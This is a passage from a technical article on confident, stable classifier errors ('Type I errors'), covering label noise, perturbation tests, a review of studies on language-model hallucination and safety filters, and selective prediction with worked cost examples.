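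A perturbation can also be too strong and change the true class. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues studied a program that searches for small image changes that flip a classifier's prediction. They looked at the altered images to judge whether the new label was reasonable. For one network that reads handwritten digits, it was reasonable in 79 of 695 cases (11%), although the paper also gives the rate as 12.86%. In one case, an altered 0 also looked like a 6. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate was about 6%. Random mild perturbations would probably change the true class less often, because they aren't chosen to cause a flip. When they do change it, the tester may record a flip that shouldn't count and so miss a Type I error.

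### Wrong labels in the count

When a story is mislabelled and the classifier gets it right, as with the match report filed under Business, the test will probably count the prediction as a Type I error, because most correct predictions are confident and stable (750 of 920 in the worked example).

A few bad labels can therefore have a large effect. If 10 of the 1,000 stories have the wrong label and the classifier gets all ten right, confidently and stably, they make up a third of the 30 counted Type I errors. Counting them as correct reduces the Type I rate from 3.0% to 2.0%, the Type I share of errors from 37.5% to 29% (20 of 70) and the residual error rate from 3.8% to 2.6%, while accuracy rises only from 92% to 93%.

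*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often the label is wrong when a classifier appears to make a mistake. It used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that two groups of people have relabelled. By one of these relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the images that one standard network appeared to get wrong, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the main group appeared to get wrong.

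The reason can be written as a short formula:

θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, θ is the share of wrong labels in the selected group, f is the share of all inputs that are selected, and c is the share of mislabelled inputs that are selected. In the worked example, f is 3%. If π is 1% and 80% of the mislabelled stories are selected, then θ is 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.03, or 27%. The share of wrong labels in the group rises as the group gets smaller, unless c falls just as fast as f.

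Testing more copies of each input can also increase the share of wrong labels among the selected errors. Guo required a network to miss the original label on several cropped and mirrored views of the same image. Each time the extra views halved the selected group, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.5. Guo ignored confidence and included images on which the network switched between different wrong answers, so these groups are broader than Type I errors. But a stricter stability test should have a similar effect, because genuine errors sometimes change when the input is perturbed, while correct predictions on mislabelled inputs mostly don't.

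ImageNet's labels are unusually noisy. Guo found that only 0.8% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 test set were wrong, judging by the most common answer from about 50 people per image. Even that rate means 8 wrong labels in 1,000, which could make up a quarter of the count in the worked example. Label errors also affect tests of newer models that take both images and text. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked a benchmark of whether such models can tell if an object appears in a picture. In one version, about half of the cases where models seemed to imagine an object were annotation errors.

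This is why the procedure ends with a second look at the labels, which takes little time for only 30 cases but may not give a final answer. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation images with trained annotators and had to revise their guidelines repeatedly as new problems came up. In an earlier case study on difficult images, the annotators looked again where the AI model GPT-4o disagreed with them. About half the time, they either admitted a mistake or added the model's answer to their own. Volkov and colleagues also warn that seeing a model's prediction can influence an annotator. A tester can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer both labels in random order, without revealing which one came from the classifier.

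The reviewer may also decide that both labels are right. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the ImageNet images had more than one valid label. Some editors might accept either Sports or Business for the story about the football club's shares, and then the classifier's answer wouldn't be an error. The tester needs a rule for such cases before the review starts.

Rechecking only the 30 counted cases biases the count downward, because it can remove errors but never add any. Some of the 750 accepted predictions that look correct may match a wrong label, especially if the classifier learned from annotators who made the same mistake. Such predictions are Type I errors that the test missed. Suppose the tester rechecks 150 of the 750 at random and finds one such error, which suggests about five in total. If the review of the 30 had removed ten, the best estimate would then be 25 errors rather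 than 20.

### How the count depends on the thresholds

The number of errors that qualify, out of the 80 in the worked example, depends on the confidence threshold and how many flips are allowed among the 20 copies. The table shows the counts for several combinations. These figures are also invented.

| Confidence threshold | No flips | At most one flip | Any number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 52 | 80 |
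| 80% | 37 | 44 | 62 |
| 90% | **30** | 35 | 50 |
| 99% | 12 | 13 | 17 |

With reasonable thresholds, the Type I rate ranges from 1.2% (99% confidence and no flips) to 4.4% (80% confidence and at most one flip). This range is wider than the 95% interval for the original rate, which reflects only sampling error. Testing fewer copies would also raise the count. If only 12 of the 50 confident errors flip in the first six copies, a tester who stops there counts 38 Type I errors instead of 30.

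Two Type I rates are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same threshold, perturbations and number of copies. A low rate at a strict confidence threshold can also be misleading, because raising the threshold reduces the number of predictions the operator can accept. So testers should report the residual error rate with the share of inputs that pass both checks, which is 78% in the worked example.

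### Weighting by use

A test set often has a different mix of inputs from the one the classifier will be used on. Suppose the 1,000 stories include 250 on each topic, and the 30 Type I errors fall mostly on Business and Sci/Tech. Two publications with different mixes of news want to use the classifier.

| True topic | Type I errors in 250 stories | Share of a general newspaper's stories | Share of a financial newsletter's stories |
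|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3 | 40% | 10% |
| Sports | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| Business | 15 | 15% | 60% |
| Sci/Tech | 10 | 5% | 25% |

To find each publication's rate, the tester multiplies each topic's error rate by that topic's share of the publication's stories and adds the results. The classifier makes Type I errors on 1.9% of the newspaper's stories and 4.8% of the newsletter's. Both rates differ from the 3.0% found in the test. The newsletter's rate is also less certain than one measured on 1,000 of its own stories, because it depends mainly on the 250 Business stories. Its 95% interval is roughly 2.9% to 6.6%.

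Zhao uses the software engineering term "operational profile" for the mix of inputs in use and their frequencies. The same article uses an old study of nine large IBM products to explain why a count of faults is not a failure rate. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use, on average. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2.

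A tester may still want to include many difficult inputs, because they reveal more errors for the same effort. The tester must then weight each input by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. If stories about the finances of sports clubs make up 20% of the test but only 1% of real stories, each one counts as a twentieth of a story. Without the weights, the test would greatly overstate how often readers encounter these errors.

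Perturbations also differ in how often they occur in practice. If a wrong answer changes only under JPEG compression, an operator who never compresses images will see a confident error that never changes. Weighting can't correct for inputs missing from the test. If none of the 1,000 stories are about elections, there is no error rate to multiply by the share of election stories.

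## How common are they in the published studies?

The published studies don't give a general rate for Type I errors. One small study counts them by name. Several larger studies count errors that meet two of the three conditions, usually confident and wrong, and either test stability in some other way or don't test it.

### Two text classifiers with equal accuracy

Kwon tested two public text classifiers on 500 inputs each. One labels sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The other sorts items from AG News, a news dataset, into the four topics used in the football example. Each got 454 of its 500 inputs right (90.8%). Under typos, paraphrases and similar harmless changes, the flip rate was 43% for the sentiment classifier and 9.2% for the topic classifier. Kwon counts 76% of the topic classifier's 46 errors as Type I.

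Kwon gives no count or interval, but both can be calculated from these figures. The 76% corresponds to 35 errors, so the Type I rate is 35/500, or 7.0% of all stories (95% interval 5.1% to 9.6%). The 95% interval for the Type I share of errors is 62% to 86%. If the count is right, the two safeguards reduce errors only slightly for this classifier. At least 46 stories must have had a flip, which leaves at most 454 predictions for an operator to accept, and 35 of those are wrong. That is an error rate of at least 7.7%, compared with 9.2% for an operator who checks nothing.

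Kwon doesn't give a Type I figure for the sentiment classifier. If its wrong predictions had flipped as often as its predictions overall, about 26 of its 46 errors would have been stable. The real number is probably lower, because the Collapse Index rated a randomly chosen error as less stable than a randomly chosen correct prediction about 70% of the time.

### Problems with the AG News count

The figure of 35 conflicts with other numbers Kwon has published. The project page lists 479 of the 500 stories as Type I, which leaves 21 for the other types. But at least 46 stories had a flip, so at least 25 of these must have been counted as Type I, which should contain none. If Kwon used the same sorting to find the 35 errors, some of them may have flipped too.

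The reported scores for error detection raise a similar doubt. They use AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Structural Retention Index (SRI)* gives 0.874 for the Collapse Index on AG News. If that index counted only flips, the 35 errors without flips would tie with all the correct predictions that didn't flip. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC could be at most

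11/46 + ½ × 35/46 = 0.62

So either the index uses something besides flips, such as changes in confidence, or some of the 35 errors did flip. Outsiders can't tell which, because the formula is secret. In either case, the index must have rated the 35 errors as less stable than a random correct prediction at least 83% of the time, which doesn't fit well with Kwon's description of them as errors that pass every standard check.

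In the same preprint, Kwon claims that the two indices vastly outperform confidence, which has an AUROC of only 0.171. A score that low means that confidence ranks the predictions in roughly the reverse of the expected order, and reversing the sign gives 0.829. The two indices always sum to 1, so they rank predictions in exactly opposite orders, and if one scores 0.874, the other should score 0.126. The preprint gives 0.874 for both, so Kwon must have made this kind of correction for one of them. With the same correction, confidence scores only 0.045 lower than the indices. With 46 errors, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Confidence did not fail on AG News, and Kwon elsewhere describes it as a strong signal there.

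The stability test was also weak. The dataset has 2,000 predictions for 500 stories, or four per story, and one of the four is probably for the original. That leaves three altered copies, for which the upper bound on the flip probability is 63%, as calculated earlier. If all four were altered copies, the bound would be 53%.

Wrong labels could also account for some of the 35. If 1% of the 500 labels were wrong and the classifier got those stories right, up to five of its Type I errors would be correct predictions. Too few copies, wrong labels and overlooked flips would all make the count too high, while the unstated confidence threshold could have moved it either way, so the classifier's true rate is more likely to be below 7% than above it. Even if a stricter test ruled out half of the 35, the rest would still be more than a third of its errors. Kwon has released the 2,000 predictions, so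 a recount with an explicit threshold should be possible.

### CrackTest

*The Collapse Index (CI) CrackTest*, also by Kwon, covered three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). It used 186 variants in eight groups (lexical, syntactic, ambiguity, semantic, compression, noise, boundary and contrastive) and found "collapse inheritance" rates of 11% to 16%. The term seems to refer to errors that carry over from one variant to related ones, which would make them similar to stable errors. However, the public summary doesn't define the term or give the denominator, and the scoring method is secret.

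If the denominator is the 186 variants, 11% and 16% correspond to about 20 and 30 of them. The 95% intervals would then be roughly 7% to 16% and 11% to 22%, so the three models may not differ. Some of the variants may also have changed the right answer, since a contrastive example in language testing is usually one that someone has edited slightly to do that. On such an example, a model could be right to change its answer and wrong to keep it, so the 11% to 16% can't be converted into a Type I rate.

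Studies of image classifiers don't establish how common confident, stable errors are. Kalita and Singh infer from averages that many wrong predictions on retinal scans were stable, but averages don't show how many were both confident and stable.

### Asking a language model the same question again

Studies of language models are much larger, but most of them test stability by repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and checking whether the answer changes. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. With sampling, the answer can change because the model draws each token at random according to these probabilities, whereas with greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable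 tokens.

Repeated sampling changes only the random draw, whereas a perturbation test changes only the input. An ordinary classifier makes no random draws, so it would return Sports for the football story every time. For a language model, agreement between samples is closer to a measure of confidence than of stability. If the model gives an answer with probability p, 15 independent samples will all give that answer with probability p to the 15th power. This reaches 50% when p is about 0.955, so requiring all 15 to agree works much like a confidence threshold.

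*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) separates the two by paraphrasing the prompt and decoding every version greedily, so any change in the answer must come from the wording. Its measure, paraphrase consistency, is the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. This differs slightly from label stability, which measures agreement with the answer to the original wording.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) graded a model's greedy answers against reference answers, then sampled 15 more answers to each question the model had got wrong. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and "inconsistent" otherwise. A second model judged whether two answers had the same meaning.

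The rule is less strict than it looks because they sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most probable answer more than the standard temperature of 1 does. Suppose a question has only two plausible one-token answers. An answer with 82% of the probability at temperature 1 has about 95.5% at temperature 0.5, and so has an even chance of appearing in all 15 samples.

Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1 to 70 billion) on science questions and general trivia. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

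Bad reference answers might explain part of this pattern. Suppose that 2% of the reference answers are wrong. A small model gets some of those questions wrong, and its answers may vary. A large model gives the right answer every time, and the grader counts this as a self-consistent error. The number of such cases would stay flat or rise as models improved. Tan and colleagues checked 300 grades by hand and disagreed with one, but they appear to have checked whether answers matched the references, not whether the references were right.

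These errors have confidence scores much like those of correct answers. Tan and colleagues scored each answer by its average token probability and measured how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.65 to 0.86 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 to 0.63 for self-consistent errors, depending on the model and dataset. They also tried semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between samples. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. That drop follows largely from the definition, since they selected the self-consistent errors for having samples that didn't vary.

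Different models seldom make the same self-consistent error. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer in 9.6% of cases. The overlap is probably low partly because the larger model answers more questions correctly.

### Confident errors that repeat

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether confident errors repeat. It covered 22,267 questions and sampled ten more answers for each confident error. Models with post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, named the same invented entity every time for 68.4% of their confident errors.

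The 68.4% is weak evidence of the Type I share, because the sampling settings made repetition likely. At each step, the model could draw only from the smallest group of tokens that together held 90% of the probability. If one token had 90% by itself, the model had no alternative. Many confident answers would therefore have repeated whatever the question, including answers that a paraphrase might have changed.

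Many newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured whether this makes their errors more repetitive. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each can answer with or without reasoning, so training and model size can't explain any difference between the two modes. Each model answered every problem eight times, across five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge problems.

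The measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Let n be the number of wrong answers to the problem, and let n(a) be the number that give the particular wrong answer a. Then

C = sum over all wrong answers a of [n(a) × (n(a) − 1)] / [n × (n − 1)]

For example, suppose a model gets a problem wrong five times and answers 12 three times, 15 once and 20 once. The sum is 3 × 2 = 6, and dividing by 5 × 4 gives 0.3. Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. C also rose in all nine comparisons when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

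However, reasoning also made errors rarer. On those 500 problems, the smaller model made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning and on 25 with it. If we drew two wrong answers at random from each of these problems, they would match on roughly 44 problems without reasoning and 13 with it (the counts multiplied by the averages of C). So with reasoning, a larger fraction of the errors repeat, but there are fewer repeated errors in total. The fraction corresponds to the Type I share and the total to the Type I rate, although C tests neither confidence nor stability under perturbation.

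Althoubi also describes an experiment by Ding (2026) that tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. When more than 80% of the model's samples agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is rough because Ding's data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions. Ding also shuffled the answer options, which is a true perturbation, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement must have come from the position of the options, so a model can evidently repeat an answer on every sample and still change it when the options are reordered.

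### Confident errors that a new wording can correct

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, counted errors that are confident and wrong but unstable by design. They wanted to know whether a model can be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They asked each question in a plain format, once greedily and five times with sampling, and kept the questions the model consistently got right.
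2. They asked these questions again after a passage that shouldn't affect the answer. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students named Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. They kept the new wrong answers and checked how many were above a certainty threshold.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. *HACK* (2025), which studies the same kind of error, reports a similar range of 9% to 43%. These percentages are often high because the thresholds for certainty were modest. Simhi and colleagues set each threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, and in one experiment with the Mistral model this was a probability of just 0.5. About 20% of that model's errors exceeded it. In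 the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, close to the thresholds other studies use.

If the plain format counts as a perturbation of the new prompt, none of these errors are Type I, because changing to the plain format corrects them all. An operator who uses only one prompt would still see a confident wrong answer with no warning. Simhi and colleagues also deliberately excluded questions the model never gets right.

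Some of the errors persisted from one passage to the other. Simhi and colleagues compared two lists of questions that produced high-certainty errors, one for the child version and another for the Alice and Bob version. They divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. When they measured certainty by token probability, this overlap was between 18% and 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. If the two lists were equally long, about a third to a half of the high-certainty errors in one version recurred in the other.

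Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, study the opposite kind of error, which no rewording corrects, and call it a confabulation. They test for it by asking a question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings. If the model never gives the right answer and never expresses doubt, they classify the error as a confabulation. If at least one variant produces the right answer, they call it a "semantic illusion".

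A confabulation is closer to a Type I error than a self-consistent error is, because the test changes the input. Unlike a Type I error, though, a confabulated answer can change from one paraphrase to the next, as long as it stays wrong. A model that names a different wrong city for each paraphrase is confabulating, although a perturbation test would record a flip every time. The answer also counts as confident if the model doesn't say it is unsure, even if the model gives it a probability of 40%.

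Kim and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on how many perturbations a test needs. Adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so a short test overstates the number of persistent errors. With about ten paraphrases, the labels largely agreed with those from all 30. Three would be far too few, because the models were sometimes right even on semantic illusions. For a typical one, the Gemma model they tested was right on 17% of the 30 paraphrases and the Llama model on 13%. The chance of a model being wrong on all of three random paraphrases is then about 57% for Gemma and 66% for Llama. With ten paraphrases, it falls to about 16% and 25%. If AG News stories behave at all like this, a test with three copies would count many errors as stable that a longer test would show to be unstable.

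Most papers on hallucination can't supply the missing counts. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% of these papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, so a typical hallucination rate mixes confident errors with hesitant ones.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines a recovery rate that would help estimate how common Type I errors are. It is the fraction of questions answered wrongly in their original wording for which the model's majority answer across paraphrases is right. The remaining errors persist under paraphrasing. Counting only those above a confidence threshold would give something close to the share of errors that are Type I, though the model may still have changed its answer on a few paraphrases.

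Some evidence suggests that more consistent models are more exposed to these errors. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models apply the same concept across related prompts. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after correcting for benchmark scores. Because the study compared models with each other, it doesn't show how many stable errors any one model makes.

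### Safety filters

For safety filters, Sahoo and colleagues reported that silent failures (errors with a confidence above 0.8) made up 72% of a toxicity classifier's errors after its embeddings shifted. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a score, and they trained it on 7,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They kept the classifier fixed and artificially shifted the embeddings to imitate a model update. They didn't test whether altering the comments changed the predictions.

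The 72% doesn't match the other figures in the same passage. Accuracy after the shift was 51.7%, so 48.3% of predictions were wrong. Confident errors made up 38.4% of all predictions, which is 79.5% of the wrong ones. The average confidence of 0.73 is also too low if confidence above 0.8 was as common among right predictions as among wrong ones. About 80% of all predictions would then be above 0.8, and a classifier with two classes can't have a confidence below 0.5, so the average would have to be at least 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

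Sahoo and colleagues describe the shift that broke the classifier as about one degree, but for random noise it was far larger. Each embedding has length 1 and either 896 or 1,024 coordinates. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate separately, so the total length of the noise is about

0.02 × √896 = 0.60, or 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so the angle of the shift is the arctangent of 0.60 or 0.64, which is 31 or 33 degrees. The paper's signal-to-noise calculation multiplies the noise variance by the number of coordinates, which implies the same total length for the noise. An angle of one or two degrees is right only for the study's two other kinds of shift, which move all embeddings in one fixed direction or rotate them.

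The result for the fixed direction is also hard to believe because logistic regression scores are linear. Adding the same small vector to every embedding changes every comment's score by nearly the same amount, so the comments should stay in almost the same order from least to most toxic. The AUROC for telling toxic from harmless comments depends only on that order, yet Sahoo and colleagues report that it fell to about chance for all three kinds of shift. This suggests a mistake in the experiment or in its description. The researchers also caution that real model updates may not resemble their artificial shifts. The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often deployed filters make confident errors.

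### What each study tested

| Study | What it measured | Result | Stable when the input changes? | Confident? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon, AG News | Type I errors in 500 stories | 35 of 46 errors, 7.0% of stories | Yes, with three or four copies | Yes, threshold not stated | Yes |
| Kwon, SST-2 | Flips in 500 sentences | 43% flip rate, no Type I count | Yes | Not combined with flips | Not combined with flips |
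| *The Collapse Index (CI) CrackTest* | "Collapse inheritance" | 11% to 16% | Apparently | Unclear | Apparently |
| Tan and colleagues | Errors repeated in 15 samples | Flat or rising with model size | No, same input | Indirectly, through agreement | Yes |
| *The Alignment Paradox* | Confident errors repeated in ten samples | 68.4% of confident errors | No, same input | Yes | Yes |
| Althoubi | Chance that two wrong answers match | Higher with reasoning in 10 of 10 comparisons | No, same input | No | Yes |
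| Simhi and colleagues | Certain errors on questions the model can answer | 10% to 40% of such errors | No, another prompt corrects them | Yes, threshold varies | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Errors that no variant corrects | Labels settle at about ten paraphrases | Partly, the wrong answer may change | Only as absence of stated doubt | Yes |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Errors above 0.8 confidence after a shift | 72% of errors as reported, 79.5% from their totals | No | Yes | Yes |

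## What does their rate show that accuracy does not?

Two classifiers can make the same number of errors and still differ in how many of those errors an operator can catch. Kwon's sentiment and topic classifiers, for example, have the same accuracy but very different flip rates. Suppose that classifiers A and B each get 900 of 1,000 news stories right. The operator files a story automatically if the prediction is confident and stable, and sends every other story to an editor. The invented results are:

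| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 820 | 870 |
| Accepted and wrong | **20** | **80** |
| Deferred, prediction right | 80 | 30 |
| Deferred, prediction wrong | 80 | 20 |

The accepted errors passed both checks, so all of them are Type I errors. The Type I rate is 2.0% for A and 8.0% for B. The residual error rate is 2.4% for A (20 of 840) and 8.4% for B (80 of 950), so a story filed automatically by B is about 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as one filed by A. But A sends 160 stories to the editor, and B sends only 50.

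### What the difference costs

Let u be the cost of an undetected error and d the cost of a deferral. Then

cost = u × (undetected errors) + d × (deferrals)

This gives totals of 20u + 160d for A and 80u + 50d for B. They are equal when 60u = 110d, which means an undetected error (u) is about 1.83 times as bad as a deferral (d). A has the lower total when the ratio is higher than that, and otherwise B does.

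The operator could also accept every prediction or send every story to the editor. The table compares all four options in units of the loss from one deferral.

| Cost of an undetected error | Accept everything | A with deferral | B with deferral | Defer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 210 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 360 | 850 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,160 | 4,050 | 1,000 |

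Below a ratio of 2, accepting everything is cheapest, and A and B then cost the same. From 2 to 42, A with deferral is cheapest, and above 42, having the editor read every story is cheapest. B with deferral is never cheapest, so the reversal at 1.83 matters only to an operator who has to run the checks whatever they cost.

The formula assumes that the editor is always right. If the editor misfiles 10% of the deferred stories, A gains 16 undetected errors and B gains 5, and the ratio at which A overtakes B rises from 1.83 to 2.24. The editor's time may also be limited. A newsroom that can check only 100 of every 1,000 stories can't use A at these thresholds, however harmful the errors are.

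### Fail-controlled classifiers

Safety engineers accept more missing outputs from a component in exchange for fewer wrong ones. A railway signalling system, for example, can treat a missing message as a fault and stop the train, but it has no such response to a wrong message that looks normal. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, applies this principle to classifiers. A fail-controlled classifier withholds any output that shows signs of being wrong, and the surrounding system then brakes, refers the decision to a person or uses another sensor. The errors that are not withheld are the hazard, because they trigger none of these responses.

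They divide the original error rate ε into two parts:

ε = φm + εw

Here φm is the share of all inputs on which the system withholds a wrong output, and εw is the share on which it returns one. They also report φm/ε, the fraction of the original error rate that the checks remove, which is 80% for A and 20% for B. If the checks are confidence and stability, εw is the Type I rate and φm/ε is 1 minus the Type I share.

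Zoppi and colleagues tested several designs on three datasets of system measurements and three of images. One dataset, CICIDS18, contains network traffic that a classifier must label as normal or as an attack. About 20% of the test data came from kinds of attack absent from training. The table shows the results when the system checked only confidence. The last column is the residual error rate, εw divided by the share of accepted inputs.

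| Classifier | Confidence threshold | Wrong before the check | Wrong and accepted | Withheld | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Set for each classifier | 12.33% | 3.90% | 9.71% | 4.3% |
| XGBoost | Set for each classifier | 12.32% | 7.60% | 15.19% | 9.0% |
| Random forest | 80% | 12.33% | 12.31% | 0.12% | 12.3% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 12.32% | 12.31% | 0.02% | 12.3% |
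| Logistic regression | 80% | 24.47% | 1.70% | 62.12% | 4.5% |

Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, and here their accuracy is almost identical. In the first two rows, each classifier's threshold was set so that 15% of its predictions on separate validation data had lower confidence. With these thresholds, the random forest let through about half as many errors as XGBoost and also withheld fewer outputs. It is therefore the better choice however errors are weighed against withheld outputs, so its advantage over XGBoost is clearer than A's over B.

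The difference disappears at a fixed confidence threshold of 80%. Both classifiers made nearly all their errors with confidence above 80%, so the check caught almost none of them. A tester who used only this threshold would have concluded that the two were equally risky.

Logistic regression initially had twice as many errors, yet it let through the fewest at the 80% threshold because the system withheld 62% of its outputs. Any classifier can reach a Type I rate of zero if the operator defers everything. The residual error rate is harder to lower by deferring outputs. Logistic regression's was 4.5%, slightly worse than that of the random forest, which answered more than twice as often.

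Other checks caught errors that confidence checks missed. On control-system data from metro trains, a confidence check reduced the random forest's undetected errors only from 12.57% to 11.44%. A separate classifier that looked for unfamiliar inputs reduced them to 0.12%, and over 99% of the outputs it withheld were wrong. Many of the errors involved an oil leak, a fault absent from the random forest's training data. A classifier that detects unfamiliar inputs has to be trained on examples of them, so this result may not carry over to faults that nobody has recorded.

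The image results were less encouraging. One network was wrong on 40.8% of the photographs in the STL-10 dataset. The strictest combination of checks reduced undetected errors to 13.9% of photographs, but it withheld more than half of the outputs, and 29% of those it accepted were still wrong.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a longer journal version by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, repeats the network experiment with other checks. The random forest's undetected errors fell from 12.3% to 2.5% when the system rejected 22.3% of outputs, but only 43.9% of rejected outputs were wrong. A single decision tree in the same study always reported 100% confidence, so a confidence check could not catch any of its errors.

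Neither version measures a Type I rate, because none of the tested designs perturbs the input. Khokhar and colleagues mention stability under perturbation as one way to spot suspicious predictions, but note that it is easier to apply to images than to tables of measurements. A slightly blurred photograph still shows the same object, but a small change to a network measurement might turn normal traffic into an attack.

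### DEM and the errors it must miss

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, use stability to decide whether to trust individual outputs, with aircraft in mind. Their method, the DNN Enable Monitor, works in four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and record the predicted class.
2. Make 1,000 random copies, changing every pixel by a random amount up to a limit ε.
3. Count the copies that receive the same class as the original.
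4. Certify the output if the count is above a threshold, and otherwise flag it for a person.

The aim is to catch adversarial inputs. Such an input often lies in a small pocket of the wrong class, so many of its random copies fall outside the pocket and get a different label. Katz and colleagues choose ε and the threshold separately for each predicted class, using ordinary and adversarial images.

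Katz and colleagues tested two networks on CIFAR-10. Depending on the class and the network, DEM caught 86% to 99% of adversarial images. An older detector, which looks at activity inside the network, caught 30% to 57%. DEM certified 50% to 99% of unaltered images, with the lowest figures for cats and the highest for frogs. Averaged over the test images, it certified about 74% for each network, so a person would have to examine about a quarter of the correct predictions. They conclude that the results as a whole don't meet aerospace certification standards.

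They also removed every image that the networks misclassified without an attack, which was about 12% of the test images for one network and 16% for the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show how DEM handles ordinary errors. DEM must certify some of them, because if all 1,000 copies of a misclassified image keep the wrong label, the count of 1,000 is above any threshold that lets DEM certify anything. DEM ignores confidence, so it also certifies stable errors that a confidence threshold would have caught.

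DEM's success against attacks doesn't establish a low Type I rate, because that rate also depends on how many ordinary errors DEM certifies. The more accurate network classified 88.35% of images correctly, and DEM certified 74% of the correct predictions it tested. By a rough calculation, if DEM also certified half of the ordinary errors, about 8% of all certified outputs would be wrong. If it certified 74% of the errors, 11.65% of certified outputs would be wrong, the same error rate as without DEM.

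### The risk-coverage curve

Research on selective prediction offers a more general way to compare A and B. A selective classifier has two parts, a classifier that predicts a class and a gate that accepts or withholds the prediction. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes performance with two quantities:

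- Coverage is the fraction of inputs whose predictions the gate accepts.
- Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. If every error counts equally, this is the residual error rate.

The gate usually compares a score, such as confidence, with a threshold. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains that the result depends on how well the score ranks inputs by how likely their predictions are to be right. Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk, and these pairs form the risk-coverage curve. Risk normally falls as the threshold rises and coverage shrinks. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accepting only the more confident half of the predictions leaves a risk of about 6%. It proposes using the area under the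 curve to summarize performance at all coverage levels.

A tester who requires confidence and stability measures one operating point of this kind. The Type I rate is the product of its two coordinates:

Type I rate = coverage × selective risk

For A this is 84% × 2.4%, or 2.0%, and for B it is 95% × 8.4%, or 8.0%.

The best operating point depends on how much worse an undetected error is than a deferral. If an undetected error causes a loss of u and a deferral causes a loss of d, accepting a prediction with error probability p causes an average loss of u × p, so the operator should defer whenever p is greater than d/u. If an undetected error is ten times as bad as a deferral, the operator should defer every prediction with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) notes that the highest softmax probability is the best possible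 score for deciding which predictions to defer if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

### Could A and B be the same classifier?

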